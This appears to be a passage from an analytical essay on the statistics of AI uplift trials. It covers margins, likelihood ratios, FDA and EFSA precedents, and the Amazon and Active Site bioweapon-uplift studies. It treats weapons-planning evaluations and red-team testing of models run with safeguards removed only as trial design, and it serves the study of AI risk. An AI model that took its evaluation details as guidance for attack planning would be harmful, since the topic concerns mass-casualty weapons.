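### Who benefits from a strict threshold

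The dispute about Bonferroni extends to the significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes 0.005, which it would relax for direct replications and very large preregistered trials, while Vaccaro and colleagues prefer 0.05 with 95 percent power. Vaccaro and colleagues also want lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, with corrected and uncorrected p-values reported together, because a strict correction can hide a real risk.

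Whether a stricter test protects the public depends on which hypothesis the researchers use as the null hypothesis. As an example, suppose trials have 100 people per group, a control group that succeeds 20 percent of the time and a margin of 10 percentage points. The superiority test is two-sided, as is usual, and the test against the margin is one-sided.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
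| Model adds 10 points; superiority test finds nothing significant | 63% | 88% |
| Model adds 10 points; it passes the test against the margin | 5% | 0.5% |
| Model adds nothing; it fails the test against the margin | 45% | 79% |

With the stricter threshold, harmful models pass the superiority test even more often, but they pass the test against a margin only a tenth as often. The burden falls on the developer, because a harmless model will now fail that test most of the time unless the trial is larger.

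Suppose a trial has ten outcomes and the developer must show that uplift is below the margin on every one. The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a model that is unacceptable on even one outcome has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that outcome's test. A correction is needed only if passing any one of the ten tests would be enough, and nobody should accept that rule.

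This removes much of the apparent conflict. "This model adds less than 10 points" is also a new causal claim, and a regulator could reasonably hold it to the 0.005 significance threshold. A warning that a model may be dangerous should not have to meet that standard. The guidelines come close to this distinction by recommending that researchers state in the abstract whether a trial tests superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. But they only suggest that researchers "consider" equivalence testing when they expect little or no effect.

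### How far a null result should shift the odds

A likelihood ratio preserves information about the strength of the evidence that a pass-or-fail test discards. Researchers calculate it by dividing the probability of the result if the model is dangerous by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds of danger before the study by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

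Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to tests in which evaluators send a model a list of dangerous requests and count the harmful answers. Suppose they send 520 requests and every answer is harmless. They want to know whether the model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.1 percent or an acceptable 0.05 percent. The likelihood ratio is

((1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005))^520 ≈ 0.77

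Someone who began by giving the higher rate a 50 percent chance should now give it about 44 percent. The evaluators would need about 4,600 harmless answers in a row to cut the odds to a tenth.

The same 520 answers are strong evidence about more common failures. Seeing no failures is only about 0.07 times as likely if the failure rate is 1 percent as it is if the rate is 0.5 percent. If the two rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that the rate is 1 percent falls from 50 percent to 7 percent. A test with no failures can therefore be convincing evidence about frequent harms even when it provides almost none about rare ones. These calculations assume that the answers are roughly independent, so many rewordings of one request should not be counted as separate evidence.

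For rare harms, Kaur proposes a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. A team of skilled attackers might get a harmful answer from a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and from an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If they tried once and failed, the odds that the model is dangerous would fall to a ninth of their previous value. The same reduction would take about 4,400 requests from the fixed list. But if the attackers would succeed equally often against both kinds of model, their failure is no evidence about whether the model is dangerous, however skilled they are.

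The same ratio can be calculated for uplift trials. If a reader knows only that a trial found no significant difference, the ratio is the chance of that result with dangerous uplift divided by its chance with no uplift. For the trials in the table, at the 0.05 threshold, this is 0.63 divided by 0.95, or about 0.66. With 95 percent power it would be 0.05 divided by 0.95, or about 0.05, which is a good argument for the power that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 without adding participants raises the ratio to about 0.89, so a null result provides almost no evidence against dangerous uplift.

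A reader who has the estimate and its standard error can go beyond the significance test and compare how well the result fits different sizes of uplift. For RAND's LLM A, the likelihood ratio for an uplift of one point versus no uplift is about 0.45, so the result roughly halves the odds of a one-point uplift relative to none. The statistics package *baymedr* calculates related ratios, called Bayes factors, for superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority designs.

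For OpenAI's experts, the same comparison gives a ratio of at least about 4, using the largest standard error the footnote allows. OpenAI reported the difference as non-significant, but the data should have made readers more worried that GPT-4 helped experts.

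## Deciding how much uplift is too much

The 10-point margin in the earlier examples was a placeholder, and a real trial needs an actual figure. A developer who is free to choose the margin can pass almost any model by making it large enough. Drug regulators have set margins for decades, but only half of their method applies to AI.

### M1 and M2

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), which is still current, distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect that researchers assume the existing drug has in the trial, compared with a placebo. They estimate it from past trials and usually take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, to be cautious. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. Setting M2 is a matter of judgment, but it can never exceed M1, because a new drug that is worse than the old one by M1 may have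 no effect.

FDA gives the example of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In past trials it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower confidence limit, 2.1 points, became M1. FDA decided that a new drug should keep at least half of M1, so M2 was 1.05 points. The maker of a newer drug, reteplase, ruled out a death rate 1.05 points or more above streptokinase's, and FDA approved the drug.

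For heart drugs, M2 is usually half of M1. For antibiotics, which have large effects, it is commonly 10 to 15 percentage points. FDA accepts a larger M2 if the new drug has some other advantage, such as fewer serious side effects, and generally wants a smaller one if treatment failure means death. It also acknowledges that the choice depends partly on what is practical. A stricter M2 for heart drugs might be clinically reasonable, but the trials would usually be too large to run.

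Uplift trials have no counterpart to M1. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug keeps some of a known benefit, and M1 can serve as a ceiling on the acceptable loss because past data show how large that benefit is. An uplift trial concerns harm that starts at zero and grows, and no past trial can show at what point the harm becomes too much. Setting a limit on uplift therefore depends only on the kind of judgment used to set M2, with no ceiling from past data.

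EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, criticized M2 in FDA's 2010 draft guidance as subjective and in many cases probably not well understood. It proposed that ruling out M1 should be enough. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, FDA kept M2 in the final version without redefining it. AI evaluators can't adopt EFSPI's proposal because they have no M1.

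FDA also says that its 2016 guidance does not cover non-inferiority trials that evaluate a drug's safety. (A draft guideline from EMA, the European medicines regulator, does include "non-inferiority of risk profiles".) Rules that set a limit on harm are therefore closer precedents.

### Diabetes drugs and honeybees

FDA approves drugs for type 2 diabetes because they lower blood sugar, but a drug could do that and still damage the heart. Cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among these patients, so FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set limits on the risk ratio for events such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

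FDA did not explain in the guidance why it chose these two values, but the required trial sizes show why the looser one came first. If a drug has no effect on the heart, a trial with equal groups needs about 120 cardiovascular events to rule out a ratio of 1.8 with 90 percent power, and about 610 to rule out 1.3. FDA also warned against applying the cutoff mechanically, writing that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.8.

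FDA withdrew the rule in March 2020, after many large trials had found no increase in heart attacks and other events caused by blocked blood flow. Some of the drugs reduced cardiovascular risk. The replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), mainly recommends enough exposure, including at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug and enough patients who are old or have heart or kidney disease. If a safety concern comes up, a company may still have to rule out a specific degree of risk. FDA still lists the replacement as a draft.

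A two-stage limit on uplift could suit an AI model that runs only on the developer's servers. The developer could offer restricted access once the model met a loose limit, and wider access once a larger trial showed that it met a strict one. A downloadable model would have to meet the strict limit before release, because nobody can recall the copies.

The other precedent concerns pesticides. Under its 2013 guidance, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) treated a pesticide as low-risk for honeybees if a field study found no significant reduction in colony size. The studies were supposed to be large enough to detect a 7 percent reduction, but one review estimated that none of 63 studies on a major class of insecticides was large enough. In 2023 EFSA reversed the burden of proof, so a company now has to show that its pesticide shrinks colonies by less than 10 percent, although the new guidance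 is not yet binding. EFSA accepts a 20 percent chance of passing a pesticide whose effect is exactly at the limit, rather than the usual 5 percent.

Risk assessors from government and industry objected that this test failed too many harmless pesticides and ignored the natural variability of bee colonies. They proposed measuring the loss from the lower end of the control group's 90% confidence interval instead of from the group's average. Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues (2026) compared the two tests by simulation in *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment*. They simulated 5,000 field studies for each effect size and study design, using the variation between colonies in the control group of a real industry study.

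With ten sites per group and six colonies per site, the proposed test passed 48 percent of pesticides that shrink colonies by 12 percent, and 26 percent of those that shrink them by 15 percent. EFSA's test passed fewer than 20 percent in every such case. The proposed test was more lenient but no better at telling harmful pesticides from harmless ones. Its nominal error rate had to fall from 20 percent to about 2 percent before it protected bees as well as EFSA's test did.

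Wintermantel and colleagues also point out that the proposed test is easier to pass when the study is bad, because a noisier control group has a lower confidence limit. An AI developer would create the same problem if it called uplift negligible whenever people with the model scored within the control group's margin of error, since small or sloppy trials have wider margins. EFSA based its 10 percent on natural variation too, but it fixed the number in advance, so no company can loosen it by running a noisy study.

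EFSA's test needs more sites when a pesticide does some harm. In the simulations, a harmless pesticide passed 80 percent of the time with about 9 sites per group, but one that shrinks colonies by a tolerable 5 percent needed about 34 to pass as often. Taking the colonies' initial size into account cut these numbers to 6 or 7 and about 25. Uplift researchers could similarly reduce the number of participants they need by testing people's skills beforehand and balancing the groups.

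### Ratio or difference

FDA set its diabetes limits as ratios, and its limit for reteplase as a difference. The numbers in use for AI are also of both kinds. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold ratio as an example of the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. Amazon used a difference, a tenth of the scoring range. The two can disagree completely:

| Control group succeeds | With the model | Difference | Ratio | A tenth of the range? | Fivefold? |
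|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 15 points | 1.75 | Yes | No |
| 1% | 6% | 5 points | 6 | No | Yes |

Anthropic has also reported ratios. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Gupta and colleagues list the ratios as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections, explaining that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic technical backgrounds. Opus 4's ratio was about half the one that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example. Anthropic still defines its thresholds in words, not numbers. In 2026 it judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the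 threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

Ratios are unreliable when the control group rarely succeeds, as happens with the most dangerous tasks, which hardly anyone can do unaided. Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed with the model and 1 of 100 without it. The ratio is 5, but it would be 2.5 if one more person in the control group had succeeded, and infinite if nobody in that group had. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 42, which is too wide to guide a decision. The interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +9 percentage points, which is at least informative.

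A fivefold limit has the opposite problem when people without the model average more than a fifth of the maximum score, because no model can then raise the average fivefold.

A ratio of grades, like Anthropic's, also depends on where the scale starts. On RAND's scale from 1 to 9, an improvement from 3.5 to 5.5 is a ratio of about 1.6. If RAND had numbered the same nine grades from 0 to 8, the ratio would have been 1.8.

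Absolute differences can also mislead when the control group's results are not what the researchers expected. In *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024) checked 48 comparisons whose margins were absolute differences. When they rescaled each margin to the control group's actual event rate, 11 of the 48 results changed, and in ten of these a claim of non-inferiority no longer held. One trial had expected complications in 25 percent of its control group and set a margin of 15 points, but only 4.8 percent had them. In an uplift trial, a 10-point margin allows success to rise by half if 20 percent of the control group succeeds, but to eleven times the control group's rate if only 1 percent does.

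The absolute difference in success rates is still the right measure for judging harm, because harm depends on how many additional attacks succeed. A fivefold increase from 1 in a million to 5 in a million may matter little, while an increase from 20 to 35 percent could be a disaster.

The ratio may be better for applying the trial's result to the real world. FDA found that as care after heart attacks improved, fewer patients died even on placebo, so the absolute benefit of clot-dissolving drugs would shrink. The relative benefit seemed more stable, and FDA used ratios for later drugs of this kind. Similarly, if real attackers succeed once in 1,000 attempts without AI, it would be wrong to add the trial's 15 percentage points to that rate. Multiplying the rate by 1.75 is more plausible and gives 0.75 extra successes per 1,000 attempts. But FDA had a series of placebo-controlled trials showing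 that the ratio was stable, and nobody has comparable evidence for AI uplift.

### Amazon's trial in full

Amazon's trial is the most detailed public example of a numerical rule for uplift. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 took part. In three of the four domains, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant science. The nuclear domain had no minimum because its scenario was smuggling nuclear material, and basic physics courses teach little that helps with that.

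Each domain had three groups, mostly of about 45 people. A control-only group spent a six-hour session writing plans with internet search, and a treatment-only group did the same with the model. A crossover group wrote plans with internet search, then returned for a four-hour session to revise them with the model. The researchers compared the treatment-only group's plans with all plans written without the model, and the crossover group's revised plans with its original ones.

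At least two technical and two operational experts, from a pool of 67, graded each plan blind. The operational experts had backgrounds in subjects such as terrorism or law enforcement. All the experts graded the accuracy and completeness of each step on 11-point scales and estimated the chances of success as a percentage. An additional expert joined when grades were far apart.

| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Chance of delivery (past plots) | Chance of mass casualties (past plots) |
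|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | not applicable |

The last two columns show a separate test of reliability. Gupta and colleagues averaged the experts' estimates for plans made with the model, took the lower of the technical and operational averages, and compared it with how often past plots had got that far. Using real cases is a good idea, but some of these benchmarks are imprecise. The 7 percent for radiological delivery comes from 3 of 42 plots, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 19 percent. The benchmarks are also lowest where past attackers mostly failed. The test has no control group, so plans written without the model might exceed the benchmarks too.

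The comparison for revised plans is also flawed, because nobody revised a plan without the model and any improvement could come partly from four more hours of work. Gupta and colleagues guard against this by requiring uplift in both comparisons. A fourth group that revised its plans with internet search alone would have addressed the problem better.

### What Amazon's rule misses

Amazon counts uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and large enough in both comparisons. This rule does not limit how often the trial misses a harmful model.

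If a model's true uplift is exactly a tenth of the range in both comparisons, random variation will put the observed uplift below a tenth about half the time in each. If the two results are roughly independent, both will reach a tenth only about a quarter of the time, even before the significance test.

Adding significance requires some assumptions. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, that the changes on revision vary as much, and that the researchers correct for 20 tests. With Amazon's group sizes, the chance that a model gets a clean result on one outcome is then roughly:

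| True uplift in both comparisons | Amazon's rule | Test against a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 5 points | 99.8% | 20% |
| 10 points | 81% | 0.3% |
| 15 points | 18% | under 0.1% |

A model with as much uplift as Amazon itself calls material would go unflagged four times out of five, while a harmless model would be flagged less than once in a million times. A rule that treats missed harm as the worse error would accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer harmful models.

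The rule is even less likely to detect uplift if the model helps with only one of the two tasks. A model that adds 15 points to plans written from scratch and nothing to revised ones would trigger the rule less than once in a thousand trials, even though an attacker needs only one kind of help. Such a split is plausible, because Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions in the two comparisons in at least one domain.

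In fairness, a model that helps with many parts of a plan has more chances to trigger the rule, since one outcome is enough, and Amazon added safeguards even where results only came close to triggering it. Testing all 20 outcomes against a margin would fail many harmless models, so a developer who switched to that test would have to choose a few main outcomes in advance or recruit more people.

A tenth of the range is also an odd limit for some of the outcomes, because the probability of mass death shouldn't have the same margin as a completeness score. Technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties from biological plans made with the model at 2.6 percent. Even if plans made without the model had no chance of causing them, the uplift would have been 2.6 points, far below the 10 needed to raise an alarm, although an extra 2.6 percent chance of mass casualties per attempt would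 be terrible.

### Working out a margin from expected harm

The alternative is to start from the harm and calculate backwards. In a simple model, the expected number of additional deaths per year is

N × k × (q × Δ) × H

where N is the number of people who try to carry out an attack with the model's help each year, k is the number of attempts each makes, and H is the number of deaths per successful attack. The added probability of success is q × Δ. Here Δ is the uplift in the trial, and q is the chance that someone who can do the trial's task also manages everything else that an attack requires. All the numbers below are invented:

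| Input | Central guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| People who try each year (N) | 10 | 3 to 30 |
| Attempts per person (k) | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Chance of managing the rest (q) | 1% | 0.2% to 5% |
| Deaths per success (H) | 100 | 20 to 500 |

With the central guesses, each percentage point of uplift costs 0.2 lives per year. If a government decides to tolerate at most one additional expected death per year, the margin is 5 points. (That allowance has to cover other models too, because small increases add up across releases.)

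One objection is that these inputs are guesses. If every input is at the bad end of its range, each point of uplift causes 30 deaths a year and the margin is 0.03 points. At the good end, even a model that raised success from 0 to 100 percent would cause only 0.12 deaths a year, so no uplift would be too much. Critics can reasonably say that a method whose answers vary this much doesn't determine anything, and that a developer can pick inputs that give the margin it wants.

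The model can't give a precise margin, but its inputs are partly based on data. The databases that Gupta and colleagues used contain 387 chemical, 89 biological and 42 radiological plots, which give some idea of how many people try and how often they make any progress. The databases leave out plots that nobody discovered and people who would try only if they had AI.

Every margin implies assumptions about the inputs, even if no one writes them down. With the central guesses above, a 10-point margin means accepting two additional deaths a year. Someone who finds that too strict or too lax can say which input is wrong, which they couldn't do if the margin were given only as "a tenth of the range".

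Uncertainty about the inputs is also a reason for a smaller margin. Suppose a point of uplift is equally likely to cause 0.02 deaths or 2 deaths. The geometric mean is 0.2, but the expected number is about 1, because the higher value contributes nearly all of the average. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, and the table gives their 90 percent ranges, the expected number of deaths per point of uplift is about 0.73 rather than 0.2, and the margin shrinks from 5 points to about 1.4.

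Few trials could test a margin that small. If 20 percent of the control group succeeds and the model is harmless, ruling out an uplift of 10 percentage points with 95 percent power takes about 350 people per group, and ruling out 1.4 points takes about 18,000. FDA dealt with this problem in heart trials by accepting a larger M2. An AI developer can instead reduce the number of attackers who get the model's help. If its safeguards stop nine out of ten attackers, N falls to a tenth, the margin rises to about 14 points, and about 180 people per group are enough. The developer then has to prove that the safeguards stop that many, and it must run the uplift trial with them switched off so that their effect isn't counted twice.

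The best way to guard against convenient inputs is to settle who chooses them and when. FDA and EFSA set limits for the companies they regulate before those companies ran their studies, while Amazon set its own limit. A developer could at least publish its inputs before the trial begins, but a government would be a better judge than the developer of how many additional deaths are tolerable.

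## Checking that a trial could have detected uplift

A model can pass a test against a strict margin because the trial could not have detected uplift. Suppose researchers set a laboratory task so difficult that none of the 76 people in the control group or the 77 people with the model complete it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates would run from about −5 to +5 percentage points, so the model would pass a test against a 10-point margin however good its advice was.

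This trial lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish effective help from ineffective help. As FDA points out in its guidance on control groups, a trial that finds a difference has shown that it could detect one. For example, Amazon's trial found uplift in its radiological domain, so its recruits, tasks and graders could reveal an effect there. That result is weaker evidence that the trial could have detected uplift in the chemical domain, where people worked on a different task.

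A finding of no difference doesn't show that the trial could have detected one. The FDA lists conditions, including depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies, for which effective drugs do not reliably beat a placebo even in well-controlled trials.

### How two groups come to look alike

FDA's guidance describes several problems that shrink the difference between a good treatment and a poor one. Most have a counterpart in uplift trials:

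| In a drug trial | In an uplift trial |
|---|---|
| Patients skip doses | People with the model hardly use it |
| The dose is too low | The model refuses questions, or people ask them badly |
| The patients do not respond to the drug | The task is too hard, even with good advice |
| Patients get better on their own | The task is so easy that most people succeed unaided |
| Patients take other medicines | The control group uses AI |
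| Patients do not have the disease | Participants already have the skill |

A developer that hopes to find no difference has much less reason to prevent these problems than researchers who hope to find one. The FDA says the same of non-inferiority trials, but adds that errors that only add noise, such as careless measurement, widen the confidence interval and make the test harder to pass. The developer therefore has a reason to measure precisely, but no comparable reason to make sure that participants use the model well.

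A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, and a ceiling effect occurs when it is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds. Either can hide a large improvement. For example, a model might triple the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) in a trial with about 76 people per group, analyzed with a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold. If half of the control group succeeds, the trial will detect the improvement more than 90 percent of the time. If only 1 percent succeeds, it will detect it about 4 percent of the time, and if 95 percent succeeds, about 12 percent.

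### The Active Site trial

The best-documented floor effect in an uplift trial comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A computer assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet with AI blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

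The participants worked alone on five tasks, using harmless materials:

- micropipetting, which means measuring out tiny volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and multiplying
- molecular cloning, which means assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production, with a virus that does not cause disease
- RNA quantification, which means measuring how much RNA a sample contains.

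The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, because together they model how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary endpoint was success at all three. Hong and colleagues told participants, who had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, what to achieve but not how.

To decide how many people to recruit, the researchers had simulated the core tasks with success rates based on pilot work. The actual rates were very different:

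| | Planned, control | Planned, AI | Actual, control | Actual, AI | Actual difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | – | – | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) |
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) |
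| RNA quantification | – | – | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.76). Active Site points out that with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

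Other measures favored the AI group. Its members succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, a statistically significant difference. The difference in cell culture success rates was not quite significant among all participants (p = 0.059), but was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session (79.7 versus 62.5 percent, p = 0.025). The main analysis followed the treatment policy strategy and counted the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures.

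After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that it helps at all. The upper end of the interval is slightly above the ratio of 2.53 that Anthropic measured for written plans made with Claude Opus 4, a model that Active Site's participants could also use. So even the pooled results of the Active Site trial do not exclude an effect as large as the one after which Anthropic strengthened its protections, though the two ratios measure different things.

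### The forecasts

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the primary endpoint before the results were in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was a success rate of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent. Although virologists knew the work best, they were the furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent.

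Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and asked them again about the risk of a catastrophic outbreak caused by humans in 2028. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent in 2030.

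How much the forecasters should have changed their forecasts depends on whether the trial could have detected uplift. Hong and colleagues say it was underpowered because so few participants succeeded. They had planned for 90 percent power to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent. With only 6.6 percent of the control group succeeding, they calculate that the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent to detect a tripling.

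### Rereading the result against a margin

Hong and colleagues ran a superiority test, so their main result is that they found no significant difference. The confidence interval is more useful. The score method, which they used for the table, puts the difference between −9.9 and +6.9 percentage points. The formula used for the earlier invented trial gives about −9 to +6, but it is unreliable when success is rare.

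The interval excludes an uplift of 15 points, the gap between the forecasters' two medians. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, also uses 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The interval also excludes the 21.6 points that the researchers had planned for and even the 10-point margin from the earlier examples, but not the 5-point margin from the calculation of expected deaths.

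So a trial that its own authors call underpowered passes a test against a 10-point margin, because success rates near zero vary little from one trial to the next. With 76 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference between groups extends about 16 points on either side of the estimate when half of each group succeeds, but only about 8 points when 6 percent does. A floor effect therefore makes a difference in points look more precise while making a real improvement harder to detect.

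If AI had raised success from 6.6 to 21.6 percent, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference about 80 percent of the time. But a gain that large would have required at least 21.6 percent of the AI group to succeed at each of the core tasks, and neither group got above 18.4 percent at cloning or 18.2 percent at virus production. A model that was excellent at helping with cell culture but useless for the other two tasks would have had little effect on the primary endpoint. No group in the trial had a good human teacher or comparable help, so nobody knows whether any kind of help could have produced a 15-point gain in eight weeks.

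The results for single tasks are compatible with larger uplift. The intervals for cell culture, virus production and micropipetting all include an uplift of 15 points, and only the interval for cloning excludes 10 points. Micropipetting was close to a ceiling, since even a perfect score in the AI group would have been a gain of only 22 points.

Limited time also made uplift harder to detect. It took until day 45 for half of the control group to succeed at cell culture, which participants had to do before they could start on virus production. Someone planning an attack may have a year. If 30 percent of novices could complete the core tasks in that time without AI, a model that doubled their success rate would add 30 percentage points, while the same doubling in the Active Site trial would have added fewer than seven.

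The trial provides only modest evidence against a doubling. The observed ratio of 0.79 is about 0.4 times as probable if AI doubles success as if it makes no difference, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give a doubling about a 28 percent chance. Hong and colleagues have good evidence that mid-2025 models raised the average person's chance of completing this work in eight weeks by less than 10 points, but much weaker evidence about how much those models help someone with more time.

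### Bad advice or clumsy hands

When the trial came out, many people attributed the result to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing laboratory work and cannot easily get from text. On this account, chatbots can provide plenty of information about biology, as their scores on written tests show, but cannot teach hands-on skills. If that is right, better models will not help novices much either.

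*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, makes this explanation less convincing. The researchers read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. Both choices depend on reading sequences, so a person can make them at a desk, and a language model ought to be good at them.

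By the original count, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 succeeded. This count overstates how many people failed at the bench, because many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, just 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method. That leaves 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12, or 41 percent, succeeded.

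Of the 65 people who failed at cloning, 17 never requested materials, 31 tried to carry out a plan that could not work, and 17 had a workable plan but did not get it to work. In the transcripts, the models frequently gave wrong advice on these choices. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem. In their data, the AI group first requested materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

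If the 31 people with unworkable plans had started with workable ones and succeeded 41 percent of the time, the AI group's cloning success rate would have been about 32 percent instead of 15.6 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at bench work. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41 percent an upper bound on the success rate at the hands-on step, and acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed there anyway. The 41 percent figure comes from only 29 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 26 to 59 percent.

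Hands-on skill still matters on these figures, since more than half of the people with a workable plan failed, but it can't explain most of the cloning failures by itself. The cell culture results also count against a strong version of the explanation. Hong and colleagues expected that task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the control group succeeded with the internet alone. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so novices may learn a good deal of tacit knowledge from videos.

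Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They and their colleagues at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, and that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' inexperience. They may be right, but experienced scientists can misjudge what beginners can do. The virologists in the forecasting survey were also experienced, and they predicted a success rate for the control group more than four times the actual rate.

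If a model misleads people and they fail, the trial has measured that model correctly, so wrong advice alone does not mean that the trial lacked assay sensitivity. The trial understates the danger only if the same model would have given the right answer to a better question. Rodriguez and colleagues found both problems in the mid-2025 models, which made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make and coped much worse than 2026 models with poorly written prompts. Both findings suggest that repeating the trial with current models could show more uplift, perhaps with a success rate above the 7 percent that forecasters expected before anyone had analyzed the transcripts this way.

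### A group that gets help known to work

FDA guidance addresses nearly the same problem in drug trials. When a company wants to show that a drug does not cause some side effect, finding similar rates on the drug and on a placebo is not enough, because the trial might have missed the effect. FDA says that such a trial should ordinarily include another drug that does cause the side effect. If the trial detects the side effect from that drug but not from the new one, the result is evidence that the new drug does not cause it.

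In an uplift trial, the corresponding positive control is a group of novices taught by a human expert. The group can be small if the teaching works well. If 40 percent of tutored novices would complete Active Site's core tasks, adding 20 of them to the trial would have produced a significant difference from the control group about nine times in ten. If the tutored group had done no better than the control group, Active Site would have learned that the tasks or the time allowed were the obstacle, and that its result provided little evidence about the models.

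The main expense is weeks of the expert's time, with people working in parallel. Using a good tutor also tests only whether the trial can detect a large effect. To show that it can detect one near a 10-point margin, researchers would have to give a group help worth about 10 points, and nobody knows in advance how much tutoring that takes. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 16.6 percent with 90 percent power would also take about 175 people per group, more than twice as many as Active Site had.

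A cheaper check would give one group a correct written plan for the step that researchers think is decisive. In the Active Site trial, the plan could have specified the right DNA and method for the cloning task. Comparing randomly assigned groups would then have shown how much bad planning held people back, which Rodriguez and colleagues could only estimate from the people who happened to plan well.

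FDA sometimes accepts a record of similar trials that reliably detected the effect in place of a positive control. Laboratory uplift research has no such record yet. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies as rare and mostly either short or limited to ten or fewer participants. If a repeat of their trial with newer models finds clear uplift on the same tasks, that will show that those tasks can detect uplift.

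### Getting the difficulty right

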